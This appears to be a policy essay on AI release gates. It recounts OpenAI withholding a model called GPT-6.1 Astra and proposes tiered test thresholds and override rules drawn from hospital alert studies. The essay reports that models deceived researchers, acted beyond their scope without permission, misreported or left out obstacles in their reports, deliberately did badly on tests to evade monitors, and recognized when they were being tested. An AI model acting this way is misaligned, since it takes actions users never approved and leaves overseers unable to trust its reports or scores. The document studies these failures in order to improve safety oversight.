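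The last row of the table is the most troubling for a gate based on test scores, because Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught when OpenAI pushed it to evade its monitors. A dangerous model with that skill could appear harmless. This mattered less for the hacking decision, since OpenAI had already put Astra at the highest level. It is a bigger problem for alignment tests, which a model can pass by behaving well only while someone is testing it. OpenAI stressed that most of this evidence came from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall.

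### The version that fell short

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Gangwar (2026) summarizes the *Journal*'s report in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. The company expected a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help. In internal testing, however, the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers, and acted outside its assigned tasks.

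Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Journal* that GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two areas (quoted in Reece, 2026, *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations*). It did poorly on alignment tests by comparison, and it had trouble with what OpenAI calls "scope authorization." It pressed ahead without asking the user's permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. An agent with this fault might be asked to draft a refund email and then issue the refund.

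OpenAI was also concerned about how the model reported back to users, according to *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, a collection of scientists' comments published by the Science Media Centre. In it, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, explained that accurate reporting means telling users what the model did and what it could not complete. Unauthorized actions and inaccurate reports are worse together, because a user can't correct an action that the model leaves out of its report.

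GPT-6 Astra had stayed in scope in every case of its launch test less than four weeks earlier, so a good result for one version can't replace a test of the next, even when the two share a name. The decline was also more serious than it would have been in a weaker model, because OpenAI counts alignment among the safeguards for its most capable models. A model that is equally good at hacking but worse at staying within limits therefore has weaker safeguards.

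OpenAI appears to have kept the promise it made after the GPT-4o episode to let problems such as deception and unreliability block a launch. Jain explained the decision to withhold the model but may not have made it. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* attributes the decision to the company, which said the model "didn't quite meet the bar." If the safety advisers recommended withholding the model and the chief executive, who normally has the final say, agreed, nobody had to overrule anyone.

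### What happened next

News outlets disagreed on whether OpenAI had canceled GPT-6.1 Astra or only delayed it. The company kept releasing models in the 6.1 family, since its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers GPT-6.1 Terra, whose counterpart in the 5.6 family was a cheaper alternative to Sol. In November, OpenAI moved on to GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's summary of the safety results compares GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that GPT-6.1 Astra never reached the public. It isn't clear whether GPT-6.2 Astra is a repaired version of the withheld model or a separate one.

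OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which includes a test called "Blocker Deception," reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work (quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). So seven weeks after withholding one model partly over its reporting, OpenAI released another whose reporting had also worsened in at least one respect.

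| Model | What got worse | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Harder to monitor | Released |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Alignment scores, staying in scope | Withheld |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Reporting of obstacles; harder to monitor in some tests; resistance to misuse, before OpenAI adjusted when the model refuses requests | Released |

These decisions may be consistent. A small decline in one area can be acceptable if the model is safer in others, and GPT-6.1's problems may have been far worse than GPT-6.2's. But OpenAI clearly allows some declines, and an outsider would need to know the cut-off for each test to check whether it applied the same standard in September and November.

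Mowshowitz argues that even equal scores are a bad sign, because more capable models face harder situations and are better at recognizing tests. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra did. If models behave better when they recognize a test, a fixed passing score becomes easier to reach over time without the models becoming safer.

### Praise and doubts from outside

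The scientists quoted by the Science Media Centre welcomed the decision on GPT-6.1 but didn't want to depend on OpenAI to make the next one. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called it "great news" and asked for independent oversight, so that such decisions don't rest only on a company's voluntary process. Barez also warned against simply training the model to pass the tests it had failed, since that may leave the underlying cause unfixed.

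Baronchelli thought it odd that people debated the matter, because nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. The comparison also supports the case for oversight, since governments set safety standards that carmakers must meet. Baronchelli added that nobody could tell from the published information how likely the model was to cause harm.

They agreed less about slowing down. Barez saw real momentum for a slowdown among the leading developers. Baronchelli wanted companies to slow the release of models with unresolved risks but continue the research needed to understand them. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield thought governments should set enforceable rules and that slowing down was beside the point.

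David Robinson had spent three and a half years at OpenAI and led the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for *The Atlantic*, published five days after the news about GPT-6.1, Robinson wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. Simon (2026) interviewed Robinson for NPR a week later in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*.

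In Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), Robinson describes OpenAI's method as trial and error, in which the company looks for problems and then improves its protections. Robinson thinks this "guarantees periodic failures" that grow as the models become more capable, and points to the Hugging Face breach.

OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices. That is probably true, and there were several examples in the weeks after the breach. But the reply doesn't answer Robinson's criticism that the improvements come too late, after things have gone wrong.

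The two Astra decisions count partly against Robinson's view, since OpenAI acted on test results before either model had caused known harm. The new gate before internal use fits that view better, because OpenAI added it after the breach. Robinson is one former employee, and people who resign in protest are likely to be more critical than those who stay. But Robinson led the safety reports for 12 launches and would have seen much more of how OpenAI makes these decisions than any outsider.

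### Counting only the gates that closed

Outsiders mostly hear about a release gate when a company announces that it has delayed or withheld a model. Suppose ten of a company's models fall short of its standard in a year, and it withholds two and quietly releases the other eight. Another company has two models that fall short and withholds both. Each company announces that it has withheld two models, but the first has an override rate of 80% and the second has a rate of zero. Nothing suggests that OpenAI resembles the first company, but the two announcements about Astra don't rule that out.

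Companies also have reasons to publicize caution. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) places the GPT-6.1 decision amid a push within the industry to slow down until safety measures catch up. OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public. Reece suspected that OpenAI timed the *Journal* story to lower expectations before its developer conference the next day. This context helps explain why the public heard about the safety concerns, but it doesn't make them less real.

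The more a company gives up by closing a gate, the stronger the evidence that it would do so again. The August slowdown is therefore stronger evidence than the September decision, because it interrupted training across the company. Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra meant giving up an October launch, but OpenAI had been selling GPT-6 Astra for less than a month and was promising more than 20 other launches at its conference. Neither case shows what OpenAI would do if a rival were ahead and the only model that could catch up had failed its tests.

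To calculate OpenAI's override rate, an outside reviewer would need a list of every model that reached the blocking evaluation, with its results and what the company did next.

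## Setting severity, thresholds and override authority for an AI release gate

An AI company should let only a few kinds of test failure block a release outright, require a written decision on some others, and record the rest. Anyone who wants to override a failed test should need the agreement of someone outside the launch team, and the company should not change a threshold while testing a model against it. Hospital studies support parts of this fairly well. Other parts are inference, because nobody has run a controlled study of executives deciding whether to launch an AI model.

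### The cases side by side

| Case | What fired | How often | Who could override | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leuven's strictest drug alert | A very severe drug interaction | Under 1 per 100 prescriptions | The doctor, with a typed reason and a password | Doctors overrode 88%; pharmacists objected to 3% of the overrides they reviewed |
| Brigham's commercial software | A drug interaction, shown at signing | About 11 per 100 orders | The doctor, with one click | Doctors accepted 8% of the most severe alerts |
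| Philadelphia's warfarin block | Warfarin together with a risky antibiotic | About 4 per 100 orders for either drug | A pharmacist, by phone | Far fewer repeat orders, but four patients got drugs late |
| Epic's first sepsis score, Michigan | A score of 6 or more | 18% of hospital stays | Nobody had to, since it blocked nothing | 12% of flagged patients had sepsis, and the score missed two thirds of cases |
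| Norwegian patient records | A record outside the user's normal access | About half of 100,000 records | The user, with a reason | Hospitals rarely checked the logs |
| Google's code review comments | A likely mistake in new code | Thousands a day | The developer | Google disables tools that people often mark "Not useful" |
| GPT-4o update | Testers' doubts | Once | The people deciding on the launch | OpenAI launched it and withdrew it within days |
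| GPT-6 Astra | Hacking tests | Once | The chief executive, subject to the board | OpenAI delayed it and added protections |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Alignment tests | Once | The chief executive, subject to the board | OpenAI withheld it |

The Philadelphia rate comes from Penn Medicine, which counted 342 matching orders among 8,826 for either drug.

People may still disregard an alert that is rare, as they did in Leuven. The Philadelphia block changed what doctors did because they needed a pharmacist's agreement to get past it. Google's comments work without such a requirement because developers find nearly all of them useful.

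### Poor alerts, poor timing and an interest in going ahead

Leuven's blood thinner alert and Epic's first sepsis score were mostly wrong when they fired. The remedy is a better rule or model, as telling staff to pay more attention would have achieved little.

At Brigham, doctors accepted fewer alerts about the same dangerous drug pairs after new software moved the alerts to the end of the order. The Baltimore hospital that dropped its intermediate alerts had a similar problem with how it displayed alerts. According to *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, a single drug order there could produce as many as 21 alerts. All except the dose warnings appeared in one box, in the same font and color, and one button overrode them all.

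The people deciding whether to release the GPT-4o update had heard the testers' doubts but wanted to launch. Fewer or clearer alerts would not have removed that incentive.

To find out why its flags get overridden, a company can have someone outside the launch team judge a sample of, say, 50 overridden flags. If most of the flags were wrong, the tests need work. If the flags were right but people change course once someone explains the problem, as Leuven's doctors did, the display or timing is probably at fault. If people understood a correct flag and went ahead anyway, the company should look at who makes the decision and what they stand to gain.

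### Which hospital findings carry over

The arithmetic of false alarms applies fully to AI release gates. Findings about repeated alerts, late alerts and one-click dismissal should also apply to engineers who sort through a dashboard of automated checks, especially if they see it for every test version of a model.

Alert fatigue probably explains very little about why executives reject warnings. Khan and Schnipper cite a large hospital system where interruptive alerts appeared 53,106 times a month and took up about 71 hours of staff time, or just under five seconds each. A chief executive who rejects a warning after weeks of discussion isn't dismissing it out of habit.

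The Philadelphia result is also hard to apply to executives, who may be able to rewrite the rule or replace the person they have to persuade. They also have more to gain, since a launch can bring in millions of users, while a risky order usually gains a doctor little more than some saved time. The trial therefore supports requiring a second person's agreement only if the requester has no power over that person.

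An AI company also can't measure how often its gate is right by reviewing a few hundred past cases, as a hospital can, so it has to set its strictest thresholds largely by argument.

### Three tiers that differ in behavior

Recent evidence from Shanghai fits the Boston finding that a tier should change what people have to do. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 123,914 prescriptions that software had flagged at an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital (*Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*).

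| Level | What the doctor had to do | Prescriptions flagged | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 1% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or give a reason | 68,341 | 54% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 3,427 | 97% |

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the levels covered different faults and nobody assigned prescriptions to them at random. Doctors might have corrected many of the "warning" prescriptions after just a reminder. The 97%, like the 100% in Boston, is mostly a result of the block itself.

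There is little evidence that severity labels work unless the system also behaves differently at each level. In *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, clinicians overrode 98.9% of alerts about milder allergic reactions and 98.5% of those about life-threatening ones.

An AI release gate could use these tiers:

| Tier | What a failure does | Which tests belong here | Example of a failure |
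|---|---|---|---|
| Block | Closes the gate until the company fixes the problem or completes a formal override | A real failure could cause severe harm that withdrawing the model would not undo | The model can help a beginner make a known biological weapon, and attackers get past its safeguards |
| Decide | Holds the release until a named reviewer accepts or rejects the risk in writing | A real failure could justify a delay or a limited launch, but the company could stop most of the harm by withdrawing the model | The model gives up correct answers under pressure more often than its predecessor |
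| Record | Goes into the log | No plausible result would change the decision | The model refuses slightly more harmless questions |

The company would put a test in the block tier if releasing the model despite a real failure could cause severe and irreversible harm. It would put any other test in the decide tier if a plausible result could justify delaying or limiting the launch. For the remaining tests, it would only record the results.

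The same test can belong in different tiers for different launches. A company can withdraw a chatbot that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. Some failures that need only a written decision for a hosted model should therefore block the release of a downloadable one.

Severity ratings can also account for benefits and alternatives. The panel of drug safety experts in *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* agreed that severity should reflect a drug combination's risk weighed against its benefit. One member added that an interaction should count as more severe when doctors have an easy alternative. For an AI company, the alternative is often the previous model. If that model already does the job safely, users lose little by waiting, so the company should be stricter about releasing the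 new one.

The size of a failure can also matter. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes a gate for AI applications that releases a version if every measure meets its target and rejects it if any measure falls below a critical line, such as 70% of the target. Engineers review anything in between. This approach makes sense for accuracy or speed, and it could work in the decide tier. In the block tier, even a narrow failure should block the release, because a model that only just crosses a threshold for weapons knowledge may still be dangerous.

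The evidence for using tiers comes from comparisons between hospitals and before-and-after studies. The evidence for a hard block is stronger because it includes a randomized trial. For the tier that only records results, Bell and colleagues found no randomized trials of passive alerts, so a company should assume that these results will not stop anyone and choose the tests for this tier accordingly.

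### A dashboard with 200 checks

Suppose a dashboard runs 200 checks on each new model, and each check has a 2% chance of failing by mistake. That produces about four false flags per release. Suppose one release in five has a real problem, and the one check designed for that problem catches it 90% of the time. That produces an average of 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 correct flags per release.

Share of flags that are right = 0.18 / (0.18 + 4) ≈ 4%

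About 23 of every 24 flags would be false, even though each check is quite accurate. If the company required every check to pass, it would hold back about 98% of its sound models. Staff would have to make exceptions almost immediately, and overrides would become routine.

Suppose a flag counts only if the model also fails a second, independent test for the same problem. The chance of two false failures is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04%, or 0.08 false flags per release across 200 checks. The chance of catching a real problem twice is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, or 0.162 correct flags per release.

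Share of flags that are right = 0.162 / (0.162 + 0.08) ≈ 67%

| | One failure | Two independent failures |
|---|---|---|
| False flags per release | 4 | 0.08 |
| Real problems caught | 90% | 81% |
| Flags that are right | 4% | 67% |

In 100 releases, the second test would remove about 392 false flags and miss about two more real problems. That trade is worth making unless a missed problem is more than about 220 times as bad as a false flag. It's probably worth making for most checks in the decide tier.

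A company would have to replace these invented rates with its own. It could roughly estimate the false alarm rate by running the dashboard on older models that have caused no trouble and counting the flags. To estimate the detection rate, it could deliberately train faults into test models and count how many the checks find. Nobody has tested in a trial whether a second check leads to better release decisions, so this recommendation is an inference from the arithmetic.

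### How much test scores vary by chance

A second test should use fresh questions, because rerunning the same test is not a fully independent check. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates two sources of chance variation. Prediction noise occurs because a model may answer the same question differently each time. Data noise occurs because the test's questions may happen to be easier or harder for the model than other equally good questions. Repeating the test and averaging the scores reduces prediction noise but not data noise.

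Small tests can also make two equally good models look different. Wang's example is HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If a model gets about half of them right, another model's score has to differ by about 11 percentage points before chance is an unlikely explanation. Comparing the models question by question and averaging several attempts reduces this to between two and four points. If a dashboard turns red whenever a new model scores three points below the old one, the cause could be noise or a real decline, depending on how the company ran the test.

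The standard correction for running many tests makes each one harder to fail. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5% across 200 checks, the Bonferroni method would allow each check a false alarm rate of only 0.025%. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), which covers studies of how much AI helps people do harm, warns that such strict corrections can hide real risks. It recommends reporting results with and without the correction. It also advises against treating "no significant difference" as proof of safety, since a small study may miss a real difference. Researchers should instead set a limit on acceptable harm in advance and test whether the effect is within it.

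Clean results are especially weak evidence about rare harms. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that if a model misbehaves on 1% of prompts, 299 prompts are enough to keep its chance of a perfect score below 5%. A model that misbehaves on one prompt in 1,000 would have about a 59% chance of a perfect score on 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a public safety test. For a harm that occurs once in 100,000 prompts, keeping that chance below 5% would take about 300,000 prompts.

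For rare harms, Kaur proposes a test that better distinguishes safe models from unsafe ones. Suppose a team of expert attackers succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed attack would then be as strong evidence that a model is safe as about 4,400 clean prompts would be that a model misbehaves once in 2,000 prompts rather than once in 1,000. These success rates are invented. A company would need to measure its attackers' record on safe models as well as unsafe ones, because a team that can break every model provides no information about which ones are dangerous.

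A precise score can also measure the wrong thing. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's tests with what its models later did in ChatGPT. One kind of test used prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For types of misbehavior whose frequency changed by at least half, these tests correctly predicted whether the frequency rose or fell only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Replaying ordinary past conversations with the new model predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time.

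The replay method predicted that GPT-5.4 would use "calculator hacking," a way of gaming its training rewards, in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2. Averaged over all categories, its forecasts were no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. Ordinary conversations provide good evidence for the decide tier, but few involve someone trying to build a weapon, so the block tier still needs to be tested with deliberate attacks.

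### When both tests have the same flaw

The 67% holds only if the two tests fail independently. Suppose one check in 100 has a faulty answer key and fails every model, and each of the others has a 1% chance of a false alarm. The overall false alarm rate is still about 2%, but a second run with the same answer keys leaves about two false flags per release instead of 0.08, and only about 7% of the flags are correct.

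A flaw shared by several tests can also hide danger. Suppose again that one model in five has a serious problem, and ignore false alarms for simplicity. If a test catches 90% of dangerous models, one clean result reduces the risk from 20% to about 2.4%, and a second independent clean result reduces it to about 0.25%. But suppose half of the dangerous models recognize the test and behave well whenever they take it. One clean result then reduces the risk only to 12%, and even a hundred more can't bring it below 11%. Kaur argues more generally that if a model decides it is being tested and adopts one strategy for all the tests, adding more tests provides little extra information.

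Models can often recognize tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models a mix of records from safety tests and real use and asked which were tests. Given one record of each kind, the models rated the test record as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model in each company's family did best.

Li and colleagues measured whether models could recognize tests when asked, not whether they acted on it, so the result doesn't prove that the models behave better when tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which reasoning models that remarked on being tested behaved much as they otherwise did. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognize the evaluation.

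A dashboard should be able to show inconclusive results. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing AI agents, puts them in their own category and sends them to human reviewers instead of blocking the release. That is reasonable for the decide tier, but in the block tier an inconclusive result should keep the gate closed, since otherwise a model could get through by making its tests uninformative.

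The second test should also use a different method from the first. Williams and colleagues found that models suspected a test about as rarely in replayed conversations as in real use, so replays are a useful complement to handwritten scenarios.

### When one failure should be enough

For the block tier, the company should close the gate after the first failure and then investigate. Suppose one model in 20 has a certain dangerous ability, and the test for it has the same 90% detection rate and 2% false alarm rate as before. Requiring a second failure would avoid about 1.9 false alarms per 100 models but miss 0.45 more dangerous ones. Acting on the first failure is therefore better if missing a dangerous model is more than about four times as bad as a false alarm, as it clearly is for biological weapons.

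A clean second test shouldn't automatically reopen the gate. In this example, the first failure raises the risk from 5% to 70%. If the model then passes an independent test, the risk falls to 19%, still almost four times the original risk. Someone has to find out why the model failed. The number of runs also has to be fixed in advance, because a dangerous model that fails 90% of the time has a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten tries.

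The same reasoning supports a precautionary trigger, like OpenAI's for Astra, when the harm is severe and a delay does little damage. This is an inference, since no trial has compared such a trigger with a rule that requires proof first.

The block tier has to stay small for this to work. With five blocking tests, each with a 2% false alarm rate, about one sound model in ten would be falsely blocked, and with 50 tests, nearly two in three would be. Khan and Schnipper note that nobody knows the best number of alerts for a hospital, and the same is true of blocking tests. A company should therefore base the number of tests on how many false blocks it can investigate properly.

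### Who may override, and how

An override should be possible even in the block tier, because the test may be wrong. A model that passes after the company adds safeguards, as OpenAI reported with Astra, does not need an override. The rules below apply when someone wants to release a model despite an unresolved failure.

| Rule | Block tier | Decide tier | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must agree | The chief executive, the head of safety and the board's safety committee | A safety reviewer outside the launch team | Hospital trial; inference for executives |
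| What happens if someone doesn't reply | The gate stays closed | The gate stays closed | Inference |
| Written reason | Required before launch | Required before launch | Inference; two hospital trials found no benefit from a forced response alone |
| Expiry | After 30 days or at the next version | After 90 days or at the next version | Inference |
| Later review | An outside reviewer, within 30 days | Safety staff, on the date of each promised action | Hospital trial of prompt follow-up, for a different problem |
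| Notice | The board before launch and the regulator on launch day | A quarterly count to the board | Inference |
| Threshold changes | None for a model already in testing | None for a model already in testing | Inference |

The day counts are suggestions, and no study supports these exact periods. Results in the record tier don't delay a release, so they need no override.

The head of safety needs protection from the people asking for the override, so the board should appoint and dismiss them, and their pay shouldn't depend on launch dates. If the three parties disagree, the model should not be released. The reviewer in the decide tier can be more junior but should report to the head of safety, not to a product manager.

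The Shanghai hospital's rules weakened its second review. When a doctor gave a reason for keeping a flagged prescription, an online pharmacist had 30 seconds to object, or the prescription went through. Reviews timed out in 295 of 1,384 cases. Doctors could also reject a pharmacist's objection by giving another reason. They did so for 60 prescriptions, and 58 of those were issued. A reviewer at an AI company should have time to read the evidence, and a refusal should stand unless someone with more authority formally overrules it.

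A written reason mainly helps the people who check the decision later. Tang and colleagues found that only 3% of flagged prescriptions with a written reason were stopped, compared with 41% of those without one. This suggests that few people change their minds while explaining a decision. It doesn't show that writing reasons makes people more stubborn, because doctors who agreed with a warning corrected the prescription instead of writing a reason.

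*Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* found that some reasons left a task to another person, even though other users often couldn't see the reason. A good reason at an AI company should therefore name who will do what, and by when. For example:

> The model abandoned correct answers under pressure in 14% of cases, up from 9%. We will release it to 5% of users. The evaluation team will repeat the test with new questions by March 1, and we will withdraw the model if the rate is above 12%.

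Unlike "will monitor after launch", that gives a reviewer something to check. If nobody does the work, the permission ends on the expiry date. Without one, an exception for a small trial could still apply after the model has reached millions of people.

Someone on call can approve urgent security fixes without waiting for a committee, but the company should count how often people use this route. If they use it every week, the normal process is too slow for routine fixes.

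This procedure still leaves the decision with the company. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra but argues that a private company shouldn't decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. Board members may share the chief executive's interest in a launch, so requiring their consent only partly solves the problem. A regulator with the power to refuse a launch would be more independent, though it would need staff who could judge the tests quickly. Notifying the regulator on launch day would be a weaker check, but it would let someone outside the company ask questions while there is still time to limit the release.

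### Does a strict gate just move the pressure to the threshold?

If people can't override a gate, they have more reason to change the rule that closes it. This is a serious objection to gates without overrides, because AI companies have repeatedly revised their own frameworks.

A freeze stops a company from loosening a threshold so that the model it is testing can pass. Once the company has run the first test on any version of a model, any looser threshold it adopts applies only to models it hasn't begun to test. Stricter thresholds can still apply immediately. If leaders think the old threshold is wrong for the current model, they can use the override procedure and explain why.

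Researchers already do something similar. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) fixes the rules for passing before an experiment, so that the researchers can't use a disappointing result to justify changing how they calculate safety. Williams and colleagues also committed to their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results they would score them against.

A freeze needs an exception for broken tests. If the answer key is wrong or the model has seen the questions in training, the company should repair the test and run it again, whether the model passed or failed. For example, OpenAI replaced a possibly contaminated test on which Astra had scored alarmingly high.

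The company should also report how past models would have fared under each new threshold. In Shanghai, pharmacists revised a dosage rule for a children's nasal spray in April 2024. Prescriptions flagged for that dosage fault rose from between two and four a month to 3,022 in May. The share of all flagged prescriptions that were stopped rose from 22% in March to 32% in April, probably because doctors readily corrected the newly flagged ones. Someone who saw only the percentages might have thought that doctors had become more careful.

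Relaxing a release threshold can make an AI company look more careful. Suppose a company tests ten models in a year, and four would have failed under last year's threshold. It relaxes the threshold before testing begins, so only one fails, and it withholds that one. Its override rate is zero, but it has released three of the four models that the old threshold would have stopped. If it published the override rate under both thresholds, outsiders could see the difference and ask whether the change was justified.

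A launch team under pressure might also get around a fixed passing score in ways that are harder to see, such as giving the expert attackers less time, choosing easier questions, or calling a wide release a limited trial. The freeze should therefore cover the tests, the number of runs, the attackers' time and the definition of a release as well as the passing score. Leaders who control the company could still break or rewrite these rules, but they would have to do it openly and with the board's knowledge.
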